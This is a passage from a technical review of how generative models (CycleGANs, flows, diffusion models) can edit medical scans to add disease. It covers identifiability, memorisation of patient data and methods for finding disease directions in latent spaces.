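A developer could choose between the shift and the flip by penalizing change. The mean squared change is 4 for the shift. For the flip, the change is 2 − 2x, and its square, 4 − 8x + 4x², averages 8. The penalty therefore selects the shift, but only because the developer has assumed that disease changes people as little as possible, and the data contain no evidence for that. Penalizing absolute instead of squared change would not single out the shift. Its absolute change averages 2, but so does that of every matching map that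 never lowers a value, and there are infinitely many of those if the map may be discontinuous.

### How many equally good solutions there are

The flip is the shift applied after replacing each healthy value x with −x. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, prove that all perfect CycleGAN solutions are related in this way. Let G and F be generators with zero loss, and let φ be any reversible rearrangement of the healthy images that leaves their distribution unchanged. Applying φ before G and the reverse of φ after F also gives zero loss. G still receives the healthy distribution, so its output still matches the diseased set, and F undoes G before the reverse of φ restores the original image. Conversely, any two zero-loss solutions differ by exactly one such rearrangement.

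There are therefore as many perfect solutions as rearrangements. Moriakov and colleagues show that at least one non-trivial rearrangement exists whenever the images vary continuously in some respect or two images have equal probability. A finite training set meets the second condition because each scan counts equally, so reshuffling the scans leaves the set unchanged. Many rearrangements are too irregular for a network to learn, but smooth ones also exist. If a smooth, reversible generator can make the images from Gaussian noise, every rotation of the noise gives a smooth rearrangement of the images. Shrestha and Fu prove that a continuous rearrangement exists whenever the probability density is continuous and positive over a region that is, roughly, free of holes.

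Networks sometimes learn these unwanted rearrangements. Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits, which it could have done perfectly by leaving every image unchanged. The network instead learned to permute the digits, for instance turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s.

They also trained CycleGANs to convert between two types of brain MRI, T1 and FLAIR, and calculated how mirroring the outputs left to right would change the loss. Mirroring would put a tumour on the wrong side of the head. It raised the loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, although the squared error against the true scan became about seven times as large in the T1-to-FLAIR direction. When they added a penalty on how much each generator changes its input, with a weight of 10, mirroring raised the loss from 0.46 to 2.31. The experiment shows a weakness in the objective, although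 these networks had not learned to mirror images.

Such a penalty does not rule out every rearrangement. Moriakov and colleagues derive the bound

loss after rearranging ≤ max(C, 1) · original loss + 2α · average distance that φ moves an image

where α is the weight of the penalty and C limits how much the reverse of φ can stretch distances. If φ swaps people whose scans look alike and C is no more than 1, the loss can hardly rise.

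### Models that use flows or noise

Replacing the adversarial training does not remove the problem. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025) shows flow-matching models turning photographs of faces into cartoons of unrelated people, much as CycleGAN did.

The training data also don't fully determine the transformation in models that edit through noise. In the one-number example, a model could produce healthy values as u and diseased values as either 2 + u or 2 − u, where u is Gaussian noise. Both versions generate the two groups perfectly. A healthy patient at 1 has u = 1, so the diseased value is 3 in one version and 1 in the other. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) points out that with more than one dimension, requiring the generator to be invertible is not enough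 to determine the transformation, because rotating the noise leaves its distribution unchanged.

A particular training method may still have only one best solution. For example, a diffusion model's loss has a single best noise prediction, which fixes the path from image to noise and back. The choice of method then supplies the missing assumption, and another method could reproduce both groups equally well but pair patients differently.

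### The same problem inside the latent representation

Suppose an autoencoder represents scans with two independent numbers, z₁ for severity of disease and z₂ for age, both following N(0,1). Then w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow N(0,1), and a decoder that first undoes the mixing produces exactly the same images from them. Raising the severity by 1 changes both w₁ and w₂ by about 0.71. Nothing in the images shows that z is a better description than w.

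Locatello and colleagues prove a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). If a model generates images from two or more independent latent numbers, infinitely many other models generate the same images from latents that mix those numbers differently. Changing one number in the original model changes all the numbers in the alternative, as *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains. A method that uses only images therefore cannot identify the true model, even with unlimited data.

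The theorem applies to training without labels and places no restrictions on the generative model. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that real data have structure the theorem ignores, and that some methods may naturally settle on the unmixed description. Still, the training objective of an unlabelled autoencoder does not support the claim that one of its numbers represents the disease. Disease labels can support that claim if the labelled groups do not also differ in age or some other confounder.

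### Assuming the smallest change

The cheapest remedy is to assume that disease makes the smallest possible change, because it requires no new data. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use a theorem by Brenier, which holds under fairly general conditions: among all maps that turn one distribution into the other, exactly one has the smallest mean squared change. It is also monotone, meaning that for any two images x₁ and x₂,

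(T(x₁) − T(x₂)) · (x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0

where the dot multiplies matching pixels and adds up the results. When each image is one number, this means that patients stay in the same order. The shift preserves their order and the flip reverses it.

Whether a change is small depends on how one measures it. Brightening 100 pixels by 0.1 and brightening 10 pixels by 1 add the same total brightness, but the squared changes sum to 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. A squared penalty on pixels therefore favours a faint haze over a dense patch, regardless of which the disease produces. In the face experiment by Shrestha and Fu, a flow trained to pair photographs with cartoons through small changes also produced cartoons of the wrong people. The method only approximates the smallest change, but the result is a reason not to assume that images with similar pixels show the same person.

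### Using a few matched pairs

Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) show in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* that one matched pair can be enough if the transformation is also local. By "local" they mean that each input pixel affects only a few output pixels, and that every input pixel has a group of output pixels with only that input in common, which makes it possible to tell the inputs apart. They choose the map with the fewest input-output connections among all invertible maps that match the two distributions and reproduce the known pair.

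The proof eliminates the alternatives in three steps. Minimizing the connections leaves only maps that differ from the true one by reordering the pixels and transforming each one separately. Matching the distributions reduces these to a finite number. A randomly chosen pair then rules out all but the true map with probability one. In the one-number example, if the map must be continuous and invertible, only the shift and the flip remain. A patient known to go from 1 to 3 rules out the flip, as would any other patient except one at exactly 0, which both maps send to 2.

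In a test with handwritten digits and similar digits rotated by 90 degrees, one pair reduced the error to 0.20, compared with 0.60 for CycleGAN. Turning outlines of shoes into rotated photographs required ten pairs, which gave an LPIPS distance of 0.32 from the correct photograph, compared with 0.65 for CycleGAN. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the need for more pairs to imperfect optimisation and to images that only roughly meet the assumptions.

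The theorem requires exact pairs, and Shrestha and colleagues do not analyse noisy ones. Before-and-after scans of the same patient are the obvious medical candidates, but they differ in more than the disease. Locality is also doubtful for some diseases. Fluid around the lung settles according to the shape of the chest and the patient's posture, whereas a small bleed in the retina may depend mainly on nearby vessels.

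### Using labels that the disease does not change

Matching subgroups can substitute for matched pairs, so it isn't always necessary to know which diseased person corresponds to which healthy one. Suppose the values above, N(0,1) and N(2,1), belong to women, while healthy men follow N(1,1) and diseased men N(3,1). The shift works for both sexes. The flip works for women but maps healthy men to N(1,1) instead of N(3,1).

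Shrestha and Fu generalize this. Their condition is that for any two separate regions of image space, at least one subgroup must be more likely to fall in one region than in the other. If it holds, a single map that matches every subgroup must be the true one. If any two labels fail the condition with probability at most ρ, then with I labels the method finds the true map with probability at least

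1 − ρ^(I(I−1)/2)

For ρ = 0.5, the guaranteed probability is 0.5 with two labels and about 0.98 with four. The formula treats failures of different label pairs as independent, so these probabilities may be too high. If the condition fails only in regions of size up to r, the error is at most 2rL, where L is the largest factor by which the true map stretches distances.

In their experiments on rotated digits, the label-based method, with the digits' identities as labels, achieved an LPIPS distance of 0.11, compared with 0.27 for CycleGAN. Shrestha and Fu later adapted the idea to flow matching. Training a single flow on all the subgroups failed in their test case because the straight paths of two groups crossed halfway, and the flow sent each group to the other's destination. They solved this by learning a separate curved path for each group.

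For medical images, the label must stay the same when the disease appears, so sex is a better choice than lung volume. Age labels also reduce confounding, because a map that matches scans within age groups is less likely to make the patient look older when it adds the disease.

The harder requirement to meet is that every healthy image has exactly one correct diseased version. Pneumonia can affect either lung of the same person, mildly or severely. For many diseases, the right target would therefore be a range of possible images for each patient. Shrestha and Fu acknowledge that their theory, which guarantees a single map, does not cover cases with several correct outputs.

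### Using a causal diagram

A causal diagram alone is not enough to determine the transformation. Both 2 + u and 2 − u fit the diagram in which disease and independent noise cause the image, so one must also restrict how the noise affects the image.

The simplest restriction is that noise is added to the effect of the causes. If the image is f(disease) + u, switching the disease on adds f(diseased) − f(healthy), whatever u is. *CAFE* (2026) proves that under such additive mechanisms, the models that fit the data differ only by constants, which cancel in the counterfactual, so the data determine the shift. But if this held for a whole scan, the disease would add the same image to every patient's scan, with the lesions always in the same pixels.

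De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues allow more complicated effects. They require that no unrecorded factor influences both the image and its listed causes, and that the function from noise to image is the smallest-change map for each combination of causes, which makes the function unique. During training, they match noise only to images with the same causes. Otherwise the matching could give diseased patients systematically different noise, and the noise u would then contain information about the disease.

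They tested the method on points on ellipses, where they knew the correct counterfactuals. With 50 steps, their flow had an average error of 0.76% with the smallest-change matching and 2.30% without it. With two steps, the errors were 1.06% and 33.6%. Much of the benefit therefore came from straighter paths, which need fewer steps. On chest X-rays, where no correct answers were available, the flow with matching edited race better than an ordinary flow but edited disease worse. They suggest that hidden factors or a poor approximation of the smallest-change map may explain the worse disease edits.

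Good scores on real images cannot replace the assumptions. The flip, for example, is perfectly reversible, so a high reversibility score would not rule it out. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues measured whether edits took effect and could be reversed, and warn that such measures do not establish identification. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which describes another image-counterfactual model, reports much better reversibility than a competing method but does not claim formal identifiability.

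### Testing whether training settles on one map

A network is not equally likely to learn each of the perfect solutions, because its architecture and the way it learns favour simple maps. Moriakov and colleagues suspect that architecture is a major reason why CycleGANs do not scramble images more often. Their experiments fit this idea. The network that swapped digits passed each image through a narrow middle layer, while the brain networks, which did not mirror their outputs, had direct connections that carry fine detail from input to output. But the tasks also differed, so this evidence is only suggestive. Even a strong bias towards simple maps helps only if the disease itself has a simple effect.

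Researchers can test how far training settles on one map by retraining:

1. Train several models, perhaps ten, with the same data and settings but different random seeds. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training images.
2. Run the same unseen healthy scans through every model. If the edit itself involves randomness, use the same noise each time, and check how much one model varies when the noise changes.
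3. Subtract the original scan from each output. Whole outputs look alike simply because they show the same patient.
4. Compare these changes patient by patient, both as pixels and as measurements that matter medically, such as the side, size and number of lesions.

Comparing group averages would miss the problem. If one model learned the shift and another the flip, both sets of outputs would have mean 2 and variance 1, and any classifier would give the two sets the same average score. But the two models' outputs for the same patient would differ by |2x|, which averages about 1.6, nearly as large as the shift.

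When seeds disagree in this way, the data and the training method have not determined the transformation, and findings about one network may not apply to another. The exception is a disease that can appear in several places. For such a disease, researchers should generate many versions per patient from each model and compare how often lesions appear at each site across models.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because ten copies of the same design are biased toward the same solutions. A diffusion model should give similar results across seeds simply because its loss has one best solution. Researchers should therefore also vary the architecture, the penalty on change and the amount of data. *Computational Identifiability* (2026) treats identifiability as something to test by searching within a chosen class of models. In its small counterfactual experiment, the result depended on the architecture,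 and more data did not always help. A more demanding search would train a second model to fit the data as well as the first while making its results for individual patients as different as possible.

Researchers can also set a task with a known answer by splitting the healthy scans at random into two groups and training the model to translate one into the other, as in the digit experiment. Any consistent change it makes, such as moving the heart or altering the patient's apparent sex, comes from the method, since the two groups differ only by chance.

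## What theory says about the function a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model's loss has a single best solution, so we can write down the function that perfect training would produce. With a finite training set, that function can only reproduce training images. Diffusion models create new images because their training falls short of this solution, and several groups have tried to work out what they learn instead. Their results suggest when two models trained on different patients will learn the same disease.

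### What a denoiser reveals about probability

Take a clean image x and add Gaussian noise ε, multiplied by a noise level s, to every pixel: y = x + sε. Dividing the training mixture x_t by √α_t gives the same thing, with s = √((1 − α_t)/α_t). Many clean images could have produced the same y. The guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean of those images, weighted by how probable each one is given y. Tweedie's formula gives this mean, written E[x | y]:

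E[x | y] = y + s² ∇ log p_s(y)

Here p_s(y) is the probability density of noisy images at noise level s. The score, ∇ log p_s(y), gives the rate at which the logarithm of that density changes as each pixel value increases.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, include a proof. Its main steps are short:

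1. The density p_s(y) is the average of g_s(y − x) over all clean images x, where g_s is a bell curve of width s.
2. The slope of g_s(y − x) with respect to y is g_s(y − x) · (x − y)/s².
3. Averaging this slope over x and dividing by p_s(y) gives ∇ log p_s(y) = (E[x | y] − y)/s², which rearranges to Tweedie's formula.

Suppose each diseased scan is a single number drawn from N(2,1), the noise level is 1, and the noisy value is 4. Noisy values follow N(2,2), so the score at 4 is −(4 − 2)/2 = −1. The best guess for the clean value is 4 − 1 = 3, halfway between the noisy value and the group mean.

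A network that learns to remove noise therefore also learns the score. If it predicts the noise instead of the clean image, its best prediction is −s times the score. The difference between its predictions under the labels "diseased" and "healthy" gives the direction in which a noisy scan becomes more typical of diseased patients relative to healthy ones.

### A disease that can be solved exactly

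Suppose two numbers describe a scan, the overall brightness of the lung and the coarseness of its texture. Healthy scans follow a Gaussian distribution with mean m_H, and diseased scans follow one with mean m_D. Both have the same covariance matrix S, which records how much the features vary and whether they vary together. Adding noise increases each variance by s², so the score for a group with mean m is (S + s²I)⁻¹(m − y), where I is the identity matrix. When one subtracts the healthy score from the diseased one, y cancels:

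score_D(y) − score_H(y) = (S + s²I)⁻¹(m_D − m_H)

The difference is the same for every patient. Let brightness have variance 9 and texture variance 0.25, with no correlation, so S = diag(9, 0.25). Let the disease raise them by 3 and 0.5, which is one standard deviation each. The components of the score difference are then 3/(9 + s²) and 0.5/(0.25 + s²):

| Noise level s | Brightness | Texture |
|---|---|---|
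| 0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.0275 | 0.0050 |

Even in this simple case, the disease direction changes across the denoising steps. At zero noise, the score difference points in the direction that the best linear classifier would use, which gives weight to small changes in features that normally vary little. At high noise, its direction approaches that of the difference between the group averages. Texture dominates at low noise and brightness at high noise, and the two are equal at s ≈ 1.22. The direction turns by about 70 degrees between s = 0 and s = 10.

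The noise level also determines which part of the disease an edit adds. *The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application* (2023) gives an exact solution for the whole path between image and noise when the data are Gaussian. Suppose a model takes a healthy scan up to noise level s under the label "healthy" and back down under the label "diseased". Each feature then moves by this share of the difference between the groups:

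1 − σ/√(σ² + s²)

where σ is the feature's standard deviation. At s = 10, the edit adds 71% of the brightness change and 95% of the texture change. At s = 1, it adds only 5% and 55%. A method that only partly obscures the original, as the retina program does, could therefore add the fine signs of a disease and leave out most of the coarse ones.

Much of this fails for real images. The lesions would appear in the same pixels in everyone, as with additive causal mechanisms. The patient's scan cancels out only if healthy and diseased scans have the same covariance, but diseased scans may well vary more because patients differ in severity. The score is also a linear function of the noisy image for Gaussian data but not for real scans.

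The Gaussian formula is still a useful approximation at high noise. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) compares it with trained diffusion models and finds that it predicts the early part of image generation well. In these early steps, the model settles outlines and other coarse features. Small lesions depend on the later, low-noise steps, where the approximation is worse.

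### Why perfect training would only copy patients

Developers have a finite set of scans, x₁ to x_n, and the training loss treats these as the whole population. The best denoiser is then a weighted average of the training scans:

E[x | y] = Σ w_i x_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖y − x_i‖² / 2s²)

Suppose there are two training scans, with values 0 and 4, and the noisy value is 1. At s = 4, the weights are 0.56 and 0.44, and the denoised value is 1.75. At s = 1, they are 0.98 and 0.02, and the denoised value is 0.07. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes how, as the image gets closer to one training example, that example's weight grows, which moves the image closer still, until the output is a copy.

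A diffusion model that reached the minimum of its training loss would, given the label "diseased", turn an image of any healthy patient into an image of one of the diseased patients in its training set. Real networks can keep the patient's anatomy when they edit an image only because they do not reach that minimum.

### Separate training sets, one function

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested how much the learned function depends on the particular training images. They shrank photographs of faces to 80 by 80 pixels, removed near-duplicates and trained two networks on separate sets with no image in common. Both networks then generated faces from the same noise. With up to 100 training photographs, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training faces with distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble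 photographs in either set.

The number of training images needed depends on the images and the network. For bedroom photographs of 32 by 32 pixels and a smaller network, 20,000 per set were enough. Larger images needed more data, but the amount grew more slowly than image size. Even with 100,000 faces, the two networks did not agree perfectly. In one example, they followed similar paths until about halfway and then produced faces of different people.

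For a healthy-to-diseased model, convergence would mean that findings about one model carry over to another trained on different patients. Those findings could still be wrong, just as they could when models retrained from different seeds agree. Kadkhodaie and colleagues showed how much the network's design matters by shuffling the pixels of every face image in the same way. The network then removed noise much less well, even though the task was no harder in principle, since the pixels could be unshuffled first.

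Later work shows that the transition also depends on training length and network size. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Their outputs became less alike once they began to memorise. Memorisation began after a number of training steps roughly proportional to the size of the training set. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) suggests that most practical datasets are large enough for training to stop before memorisation begins. Larger networks need more data to avoid memorising. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026), going from 512 to 1,024 training images raised the share of new outputs from 34% to 100% for one network, but from 17% to 84% for a larger one.

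*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that linear denoisers trained on separate sets of 1,000 faces differ in overall layout at high noise and in fine details at low noise. If medical models behave similarly, two of them could both make a lung look cloudier but add different small lesions.

### What the denoiser keeps

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also examined which parts of an image the network keeps. They used its Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. For the best denoiser, the Jacobian equals the covariance of the possible clean images given y, divided by s². Its eigenvectors e_k are image patterns, and its eigenvalues λ_k are the factors by which the denoiser multiplies them. Their networks had no constant terms, so they could write the output exactly as

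f(y) = Σ λ_k(y) ⟨y, e_k(y)⟩ e_k(y)

where ⟨y, e_k⟩ measures how strongly the pattern e_k is present in y. A factor near 1 keeps a pattern, and a factor near 0 removes it.

In the Gaussian example, the patterns are brightness and texture, and the factors are σ²/(σ² + s²). At s = 1, the denoiser keeps 90% of a scan's deviation from average brightness and 20% of its deviation from average texture. These patterns and factors are the same for every patient.

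The trained networks' patterns changed with the image. For a face, they looked like waves running along its outlines and across its smooth areas, and finer waves had smaller factors. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call this a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. They tested the networks on artificial pictures made of smooth regions with smooth borders, for which mathematicians already knew that such bases work best, and the networks removed noise almost as well as theory allows.

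The networks did less well on pictures of a single disk, which varied only in the disk's horizontal and vertical position, its size, its brightness and the background's brightness. At low noise, the best denoiser would keep only five patterns, but the network also kept some waves along the disk's edge and in the background, along with some noise. A round lesion on an even background looks somewhat like these disks, so a denoiser may have similar trouble with it.

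*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds further evidence that U-Nets, which shrink an image and then enlarge it again, use such a basis, but not that transformers do, which exchange information between all parts of an image. The Jacobian describes only how a network's output depends on its input. It doesn't describe the activations in between, such as those in the narrow middle of a U-Net, where researchers have searched for disease directions.

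### Predicting individual outputs from patches

Kamb and Ganguli derived a formula that predicts individual outputs of small diffusion models. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image, and assumed two restrictions, locality and translation symmetry. Under locality, each output pixel depends only on a patch of the noisy image around it. Under translation symmetry, shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

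The best denoiser under these restrictions compares the patch around each pixel with every patch of the same size in the training images:

denoised pixel = Σ w_φ · (centre pixel of φ), with w_φ proportional to exp(−‖patch of y − φ‖² / 2s²)

The sum runs over all training patches φ. The weights work as they do for whole images, but distant parts of the picture can now resemble different training images, so the result is a mosaic. With one all-black and one all-white training image and patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the formula can generate any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it, and there are a huge number of these patterns.

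The formula needs no training, but Kamb and Ganguli had to measure the patch size in a trained network at each noise level. It was large at high noise and less than about 5 pixels across near the end of generation. They gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. For four collections of small images (digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects), they report median values of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-predicted network on each. The formula also reproduced the network's mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, parts of the picture more than a few pixels apart develop independently, so nothing keeps the number of legs at two.

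The match was worse for a network with attention layers, which violate the locality assumption. The median r² fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 reached by the formula for perfect training. The network often produced a recognisable object where the local formula gave a less coherent mosaic. The assumption of translation symmetry also failed for a U-Net trained on faces. A version of the formula that compares each patch only with training patches from the same position predicted this network better, probably because eyes and mouths appear in similar places across images. Organs also appear in similar places on chest X-rays, so this version would be the natural one to try on medical scans.

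Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, reimplemented the formula and found a weaker match with a standard network on the everyday objects, with an r² of 0.66. A linear filter based on the same idea as the Gaussian example reached 0.72. A second trained network matched the first with an r² of 0.93, so the formula leaves much of what the networks have in common unexplained. The researchers raised the r² of a related formula from 0.67 to 0.76 by replacing hard-edged patches with gradual weights fitted to a trained network and adding generated images to the patch collection. Fitting the weights makes the formula more accurate but less independent as a prediction of what networks learn.

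*Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) argues that a local denoiser, which sees only a small patch around each pixel, is enough early and late in denoising but must fail in a narrow interval between. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) relates a local denoiser's error to how much information distant pixels add about a region once the nearby pixels are known. This error could matter for a disease such as heart failure, where signs in different parts of the chest occur together.

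Kadkhodaie and colleagues, Kamb and Ganguli, and Niedoba and colleagues did not test their theories on medical scans or disease edits. A direct test would apply the patch formula twice to the same noisy scan, once with patches from healthy training scans and once with patches from diseased ones. One could then compare the difference between the two results with the change that a trained model makes when its label switches from "healthy" to "diseased".

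### Medical datasets are often small enough to memorise

Medical collections are often much smaller than the face datasets. *Denoising diffusion probabilistic models for 3D medical image generation* reports stable training with about 1,000 scans, but a model can train stably and still memorise the scans it was trained on.

Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, measured how often this happens. They trained diffusion models on compressed latents of scans, without disease labels, and generated as many scans as there were in the training set. A separate network looked for copies, including rotated or flipped ones. It counted a generated scan as a copy if it resembled a training scan more closely than 95% of the nearest matches between training scans and scans the generator had never seen. These are the results for MONAI,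 the program whose images radiologists rated best overall:

| Type of scan | Training scans | Training scans copied | Generated scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT of heart arteries | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

When results from a second program, tested on the three smaller collections, are included, an average of 37.2% of training scans were copied and 68.7% of generated scans were identified as copies. The second figure is higher because a model can copy the same patient repeatedly.

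Two experts reviewed 50 of the X-rays that the detector had flagged as copies. Each judged that six were not copies, and they classed 38 and 31 of the others as copies with small structural differences, such as missing vessels or foreign objects. Compared with one person's manual labels, the detector found 81% to 100% of copies, depending on the scans and the program, and wrongly flagged 5% to 15% of new images. The exact rates of copying are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size could not account for most of it.

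More data reduced the share of training images that the model copied. When Dar and colleagues increased the X-ray collection from 5,000 to 20,000 and showed the model each image as many times as before, the number of copied images rose from about 2,700 to 3,500, but the share fell from roughly 54% to 18%. With a fixed number of training steps, the model copied only 5.7% of the 20,000. Randomly flipping and rotating the images during training reduced the share copied from 32.6% to 5.6% for 10,000 X-rays, but only from 40.5% to 36.0% for the heart scans. Flipping and rotating also blurred or removed some small structures, such as wires, and might do the same to small lesions.

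The type of scan seems to matter too. In *RELICT-NI*, a study of brain images, raters judged by eye that 90% of generated head CT scans were replicas of training scans, compared with 10% of generated magnetic resonance images of blood vessels.

These studies tested models that generate whole scans from noise. A healthy-to-diseased model starts with the patient's own scan, which may make it less likely to copy someone else's anatomy, but it could still copy a lesion from the training scans. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* reports that generated tumours resembled training examples more than the healthy anatomy did, possibly because each tumour has an unusual shape and position. A check that compares whole scans could miss a copied lesion. Researchers can cut out the region that the edit changed and find the most similar lesion in the training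 scans. If that match is much closer than the best match among an equal number of lesions from patients outside the training set, the model has probably reproduced one patient's lesion.

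## Finding a disease direction in the latent space

When the data are Gaussian, a formula gives the disease direction. In a trained network, researchers have to estimate it from labelled images and then test what it does. They usually proceed in five steps:

1. Choose a latent space, the place in the network from which to take the latents.
2. Run labelled scans through the network and save the latent of each, keeping some patients aside for testing.
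3. Compute a disease direction d from the saved latents.
4. Encode a healthy scan from one of the test patients, add a·d for several strengths a, and decode each result.
5. Compare the decoded images with the unedited reconstruction, and note everything that changed, not only the disease.

### Choosing the latent space

An autoencoder has an obvious latent space between its encoder and decoder, but a diffusion model has several candidates. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) lists the encoded text prompt, the compressed image in models that work on an autoencoder's latents, and the internal activations. The noise x_T is another candidate, but directions in it are hard to estimate. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues computed a direction that makes faces smile. They needed only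 a few labelled examples when they used activations from the middle of the network, but more than 200 to get a similar result from x_T.

These middle activations come from the bottleneck of a U-Net, where the image is at its smallest. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) named this space h-space. In the face model that Haas and colleagues studied, a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers, shrinks to an 8 by 8 grid with 512 numbers at each position, or 32,768 in total. The network produces a new grid h_t at every denoising step t, so a direction in h-space consists of one vector v_t per step, and the edit replaces h_t with h_t + a·v_t.

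Kwon and colleagues claim that h-space has several properties, including homogeneity, linearity and consistency. Homogeneity means that the same vector has the same effect on different images. Linearity means that a longer vector has a proportionally stronger effect and that adding vectors combines their effects. Consistency means that these properties hold across denoising steps. If a medical model had all these properties, one vector would describe how the disease changes every patient.

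The evidence comes from non-medical images. Kwon and colleagues used faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits. Haas and colleagues found that the main directions were harder to interpret in models trained on churches and bedrooms, whose layout varies more than that of faces. Organs on chest X-rays stay in roughly the same place from image to image, as facial features do, but the position of many lesions varies.

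Trained directions also seem more consistent than activations taken straight from the network. In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) wanted to extract directions for written concepts such as "a female doctor" and found that the activations were noisy and depended heavily on the denoising step. They got stable directions only after adding a component that lets the model predict the finished image in one step.

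H-space also doesn't contain the whole image. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces but kept the noise the same, features such as gender swapped while the backgrounds stayed. A U-Net has direct connections that carry fine detail around the bottleneck. Those connections might carry a microaneurysm a few pixels wide, and a search of h-space could then miss it.

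Some medical models have a latent space designed for editing images. A diffusion autoencoder adds an encoder that summarises the image in a short vector z, often of 512 numbers, which the denoiser receives at every step. Developers train the encoder and denoiser together on the usual noise-prediction loss, without disease labels. To edit a scan, they compute its z and its noise x_T, move z a distance a along the disease direction d to get z + a·d, and run the denoiser from the same x_T with the new vector. Reusing x_T preserves details that z leaves out.

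### Ways of computing the direction

#### Difference of means

The simplest direction is the average latent of diseased scans minus the average latent of healthy ones. Haas and colleagues applied this method to generated faces, which come without labels, so they had a classifier score each face for an attribute and used the highest- and lowest-scoring faces as the two groups. Any mistakes the classifier makes therefore affect the direction.

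#### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe computes a score w·z + b and calls a scan diseased if the score is above zero. The weights w form a vector perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, and researchers can use it as the disease direction. When the two classes are scans with and without a named concept, such as "enlarged heart", they call w a concept activation vector.

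The vector that best separates two groups can differ from the vector that leads from one to the other. Suppose disease raises z₁ by 1 and does not change z₂, and that within each group both numbers have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0). The best probe has weights proportional to S⁻¹(1, 0), where S is the within-group covariance matrix, and therefore to (1, −0.8). Subtracting part of z₂ cancels some of the ordinary variation in z₁ and makes the probe more accurate. But adding these weights to a patient's latent also lowers z₂, which the disease does not do.

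#### The gradient of a classifier

Latent shift, a method from 2021, uses a classifier f that takes images as input. The edit is

z′ = z + a·∇_z f(G(z))

where G is the decoder and the gradient ∇_z f(G(z)) shows which small change to z would raise the classifier's score fastest. Since the gradient depends on z, each patient can get a different direction.

*Using StyleGAN for Visual Interpretability of Deep Learning Models on Medical Images*, a 2020 workshop abstract, describes searching StyleGAN's latent space for the direction that best changes a classifier's prediction on histology and radiology images. StylEx, a later method, uses the classifier while training the StyleGAN.

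When the classifier is a logistic regression on z itself, the gradient method gives every patient the same direction, which is the classifier's weight vector w. The loss for the target "diseased" is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of disease, and its gradient with respect to z is −(1 − p)·w. A step against the gradient therefore moves z along w. The length of the step is proportional to 1 − p, so it varies between patients and shrinks as p approaches 1.

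#### Searching without labels

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which latents vary most. Haas and colleagues used it to find directions for pose, gender, age and smiling in the h-space of a face model. People still had to look at the edited images and name each direction.

Another method trains a set of directions together with a second network, the reconstructor. The computer picks a direction and a distance at random, shifts a latent that far in that direction, and decodes the latent into an image before and after the shift. The reconstructor takes both images and predicts the direction and the distance. Training improves these predictions and adjusts the directions to make them easier to tell apart.

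Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022) tried this in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, using 246,016 slices from chest CT scans of 1,010 patients. They trained two generators, each with a latent of 32 numbers, and searched for 32 or 100 directions. Eight interpretable directions appeared consistently: width, height, size, rotation, thickness, breast size, vertical position in the picture and position along the body. None corresponded to a disease, although some of the scans came from lung cancer screening. Schön, who had no formal training in reading medical images, named the directions, and the team acknowledges that an experienced reader might have found more. Shrinking the slices to 128 by 128 pixels and compressing each into 32 numbers may also have removed small lesions.

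A direction can be easy for the reconstructor to recognise and still be useless. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to h-space. The first version of the adapted method turned every handwritten digit into the same meaningless pattern, which made the direction very easy to guess. The researchers then added a discriminator to keep the shifted images realistic.

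| Method | What it needs | Same direction for every patient? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
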